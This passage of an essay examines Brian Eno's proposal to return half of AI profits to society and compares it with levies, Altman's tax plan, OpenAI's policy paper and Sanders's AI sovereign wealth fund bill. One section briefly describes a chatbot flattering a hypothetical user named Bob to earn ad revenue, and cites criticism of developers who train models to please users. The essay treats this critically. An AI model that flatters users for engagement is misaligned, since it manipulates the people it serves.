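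Eno's letter goes too far when it says that people who knowingly build systems that "can enable war crimes" become complicit in them, because almost any general-purpose technology can do that, including an operating system. His demand was narrower and easier to defend. The dispute illustrates his point about ownership better than anything he has said about chatbots, because Microsoft's managers could decide whether an army kept its software, and the people living under that army had no vote. Outsiders could only influence the decision, as they did in September 2025, when the managers cut off some services to a unit of the ministry after The Guardian reported that it was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

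*Aurum* is harder to reconcile with his views. Simpson reports that Eno gave Apple the album exclusively so he could use its Spatial Audio technology, which places sounds around the listener. He chose to let one company decide who could hear the album for the sake of a format. The deal doesn't refute his argument about AI or even contradict it, since he has never asked anyone to boycott the technology. But it makes his harshest remark more difficult to interpret, because when he calls AI's owners some of the worst people to be in charge of it, he doesn't say whether he means the ones he works with.

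Eno revived his label Opal partly because two records "had disappeared", according to the interview that WGAU carried. He can reissue them there without asking anyone. Someone who dislikes the owners of AI can't build their own leading model, because training one costs far more than running a small record label.

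## What Eno would do: return half the profits to society

Eno's one concrete proposal is that half of all the profits from what AI generates go straight back to society "in some way", which he said "wouldn't be a bad idea". He was replying to Klein, who had said that AI companies fed everything he ever wrote for the internet into their machines, and that somebody ought to send him a royalty cheque, though perhaps it should go to society instead. Eno found the principle obvious, but admitted that it sounds like "socialism of some kind".

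### From scenius to a shared claim

Eno's reasoning begins with scenius, a word he coined after studying early twentieth-century Russian painting. In about twenty years, Russian artists produced Suprematism, Constructivism and several other movements. Eno found that people who may never have painted had mattered a great deal, though the credit usually goes to a few brilliant painters such as Kandinsky and Tatlin. Collectors chose artists to support, and brought pictures home from Paris so that painters in Moscow and St Petersburg could see what was happening there. Other people ran salons where artists met, and a café owner let them eat on credit, knowing that this helped the scene.

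Eno thinks knowledge grows in the same way. A language model learns from text written by millions of people, who learned what they knew from millions of others. He says that since society as a whole produced this material, its use should reward society. Eno would let the companies keep half the profits for the useful work of collecting the material and making it available. He imagines them admitting that they aren't the geniuses, only the people who know how to "corral it all".

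One problem with this argument is that almost everything comes out of a scene, including Eno's own records. He told Klein that Steve Reich's *It's Gonna Rain* changed music for him, and that Terry Riley was also layering sound with two tape recorders in the 1960s. Yet nobody expects Eno to give half his royalties to society. Klein recognised the problem and answered that AI companies use other people's work on a far larger scale. Something he said later offers a better answer. Google sends readers to the websites it finds, whereas a chatbot answers the question itself and most people stop there, so the writers it learned from lose readers and advertising. Reich lost nothing when Eno learned from him. But this is a reason to compensate the people who lose, and Eno wants to pay everybody. Neither version of the argument justifies a share of 50 per cent rather than 10 or 90.

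In Morozov and Eno, Eno complains that AI learns from only a slice of the world's knowledge, mainly in English. This makes it harder to say who "society" is. If the money is a reward for contributing, most of it should go to people who have published a lot in English, such as Eno and Klein, and hardly any to a farmer in Laos. The farmer's contribution to the model can't justify giving her as much as them. One could argue that she deserves a share because AI will change her life too, but Eno would need to make that argument separately.

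### What half the profits would come to

The table compares Eno's idea with a levy on revenue and a public shareholding. Both companies are invented, and the amounts per person assume 340 million Americans.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $30bn | $40bn |
| Yearly profit | Loss of $10bn | $10bn |
| Value of all its shares | $400bn | $400bn |
| Half the profits | Nothing | $5bn a year, or $15 each |
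| Levy of 5 per cent on revenue | $1.5bn a year, or $4 each | $2bn a year, or $6 each |
| Half the shares | $200bn once, or $588 each | $200bn once, or $588 each |

If Company B's $5 billion were split equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about 60 cents. To pay every American $1,000 a year from half its profits, the industry would have to earn $680 billion a year.

A levy on revenue raises money from both companies and is harder to avoid. Company B could spend its $10 billion on new computers and, depending on the accounting rules, report much less profit, but it could not easily hide its sales. But the levy would increase Company A's loss to $11.5 billion, and both companies would probably pass some of the cost on to their customers. Shares have value before a company has earned anything because their price reflects the profits that investors expect later, though they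 can lose that value very quickly.

In October 2025, Klein objected that AI companies weren't making enough profit for Eno's idea to matter, since they took in far more venture capital than revenue. OpenAI now expects about $35 billion in revenue and $45 billion in cash burn for 2026, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). It forecasts another $40 billion of cash burn in 2027. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts its operating loss for the third quarter alone at $10.9 billion. Returning half of OpenAI's profits would therefore give society nothing this year, and probably nothing next year.

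Anthropic is closer to making money, but whether it has made a profit depends on how profit is defined. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. But $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss. On its ordinary operations Anthropic lost $693 million, or made $1.6 billion if one also leaves out pay in shares and some charitable gifts. Eno's scheme would have raised either nothing or about $800 million, a little over $2 for each American.

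Klein's comparison still holds for Anthropic, although most of the money no longer comes from venture capitalists. The company raised $65 billion in May and more than $100 billion when it went public in November, while its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that the offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Dina writes that its value had fallen to $1.4 trillion by early December. Half of that is $700 billion, or about $2,060 for each American, which shows why anyone who wants to share the wealth of AI soon would ask for stock. However, the public's half would have lost $50 billion in two weeks.

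Profits from AI may also go to the companies that supply the computing. Anthropic has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion and can't cancel 70 per cent of them, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Its suppliers include Microsoft and Amazon, which could make large profits from AI even if Anthropic never does. Eno spoke of profits from everything AI generates, but he didn't say whether that includes the profits of companies that rent out the computers.

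### Taxes, funds and shares

Klein's other suggestion was that the tax system could simply do the job. The United States already taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, and Congress could set a higher rate for AI companies. Taxation even has an advantage over what Eno described. If a company loses $10 billion one year and earns $10 billion the next, it has made nothing over the two years, yet it would owe $5 billion under a rule that takes half of any profit immediately. Ordinary corporate taxes let companies set most of their earlier losses against later profits. (For OpenAI, this could put off the first payment by many years.)

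Klein still wanted a separate category, closer to sharing than to taxation, and Eno agreed. Eno would write the share "into the whole machinery itself so that nobody has to make a decision". That sounds harder than he suggests. Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and for decades a formula set the amount. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the payment to help the state's budget, and politicians have argued over the amount ever since. One benefit of a separate fund is that Alaskans notice when somebody cuts the dividend.

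The heads of AI companies have made similar proposals. In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed an annual tax of 2.5 per cent on the market value of large companies, payable in shares, along with a tax on private land. Every American adult would receive an annual payment in cash and shares, which he estimated could reach $13,500 within a decade. His tax would apply to all large companies, so it doesn't rely on any claim about who made the training data. It would also raise money from companies that had yet to make a profit. Altman later discussed how to tax advanced AI with the economist William Gale in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*. He said there that AI should arrive gradually so that society has time to adapt, which Eno would call friction.

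OpenAI returned to the subject in April 2026 with a policy paper. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed taxes on automated labour and a national wealth fund that would pay citizens directly. AI companies would help start the fund with their own contributions, according to The Next Web (2026). The Decoder lists corporate taxes on AI earnings among the paper's other recommendations. Dario Amodei has written that taxes on AI companies could pay for a universal basic income, according to Quartz (2026). Readers of Eno's harshest remarks about AI's owners might not expect so many of them to say they would share the money, though they don't have to pay anything until a government requires it.

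The proposal closest to Eno's came from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, who introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in June 2026. Sanders argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on the collective knowledge of humanity, so humanity must benefit from the wealth. Like Eno, he settled on 50 per cent, but of the stock, which he called "far more valuable" than the profits. AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI revenue would hand over the shares once. Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants* values the fund at about $7 trillion. A 5 per cent dividend would give every American more than $1,000 a year.

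That dividend would cost $350 billion a year. AI companies that spend everything they earn won't pay for it, so the fund would have to sell shares. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, the public's stake in the companies would fall from half to about 30 per cent after ten years.

Under the bill, the American government would collect the shares and Americans would receive the dividends. Eno doesn't specify who would collect the money, and he says only that it should go to "society", which could mean a British taxpayer, an American one or everyone on Earth. Sanders bases his claim on the knowledge of all humanity, but his bill would pay only Americans. Eno, who lives in London and has contributed a good deal to the culture that AI learns from, would get nothing. Britain could not easily take half of an American company under a similar bill, but it could tax what the company sells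 there.

### Payment and permission

Eno also told Klein that, if the aim is to inspire confidence in the AI companies, people should "willingly participate" and not have the arrangement forced on them. He imagines the companies thanking everyone for their writing and asking permission to redistribute the proceeds. This is hard to reconcile with a system in which nobody has to make a decision. Under Eno's plan, a novelist who doesn't want a model to learn from her books would get her share of the profits but couldn't refuse to let the model use her work. Asking permission means little if people can't refuse, and by the time most people heard about AI, the companies had already used their work.

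She may also want to be paid as the author of particular books. Eno would pay society instead because individual use is "quite hard to meter", which is true of a sentence in a chatbot's answer but less true of whole books. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement didn't establish a general right to payment, because it was over pirated copies and the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal. But it did involve drawing up a list of the books. At $15 a year from Company B, an author would need 200 years to receive as much as the settlement offered for one book.

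Paying authors leaves out the café owner and most of the other people who contribute to a scene, because they never produce anything with their name on it. Eno coined the word "scenius" partly to give them credit. A country could let authors license or withhold their work and also tax whatever profits remain. That would fit his wish for willing participation better than his own proposal does, although it would require more decisions than he would like.

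### What the money would not change

Sharing the profits would do little about the pursuit of engagement, which Eno blames for what happened to social media. Flattering Bob, the invented user, earned the chatbot's company an extra $2 from adverts. If the company had to give half of that to society, it would still earn $1 by flattering him. A company that wants the largest possible profit will usually behave in much the same way when it keeps only half. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) blames developers for choosing to train models that please users with flattery. They could choose differently now, but a tax on profits gives them no reason to.

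The government might even become less willing to intervene, since it would receive Bob's other dollar. American states have been in a similar position since 1998, when the big tobacco companies agreed to make yearly payments that depend partly on how many cigarettes they sell. The states want people to stop smoking, but they receive less money when people do.

Sanders's bill goes further than Eno on this point. Newsday reported that it would give the public direct influence over the companies' decisions. An independent commission would manage the fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, and Sanders says Americans must be able to slow AI down. Shares alone might not give the public enough control, since the founders' special share at Anthropic would outvote a public half unless the law changed that too.

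Eno never describes how a company run for the public good would work. Morozov at least calls for public alternatives to the present companies, but Eno doesn't say who would appoint the managers, what they would pursue instead of profit, or what would happen when the public disagreed about what was good for it. Sanders's commission would have to answer these questions. It would have one advantage over today's owners, because a fund that held half of every leading company would gain little when one beat another to market, and could ask all of them to wait. The arrangement would also put one small group of people in a position to influence every leading AI company in the country.
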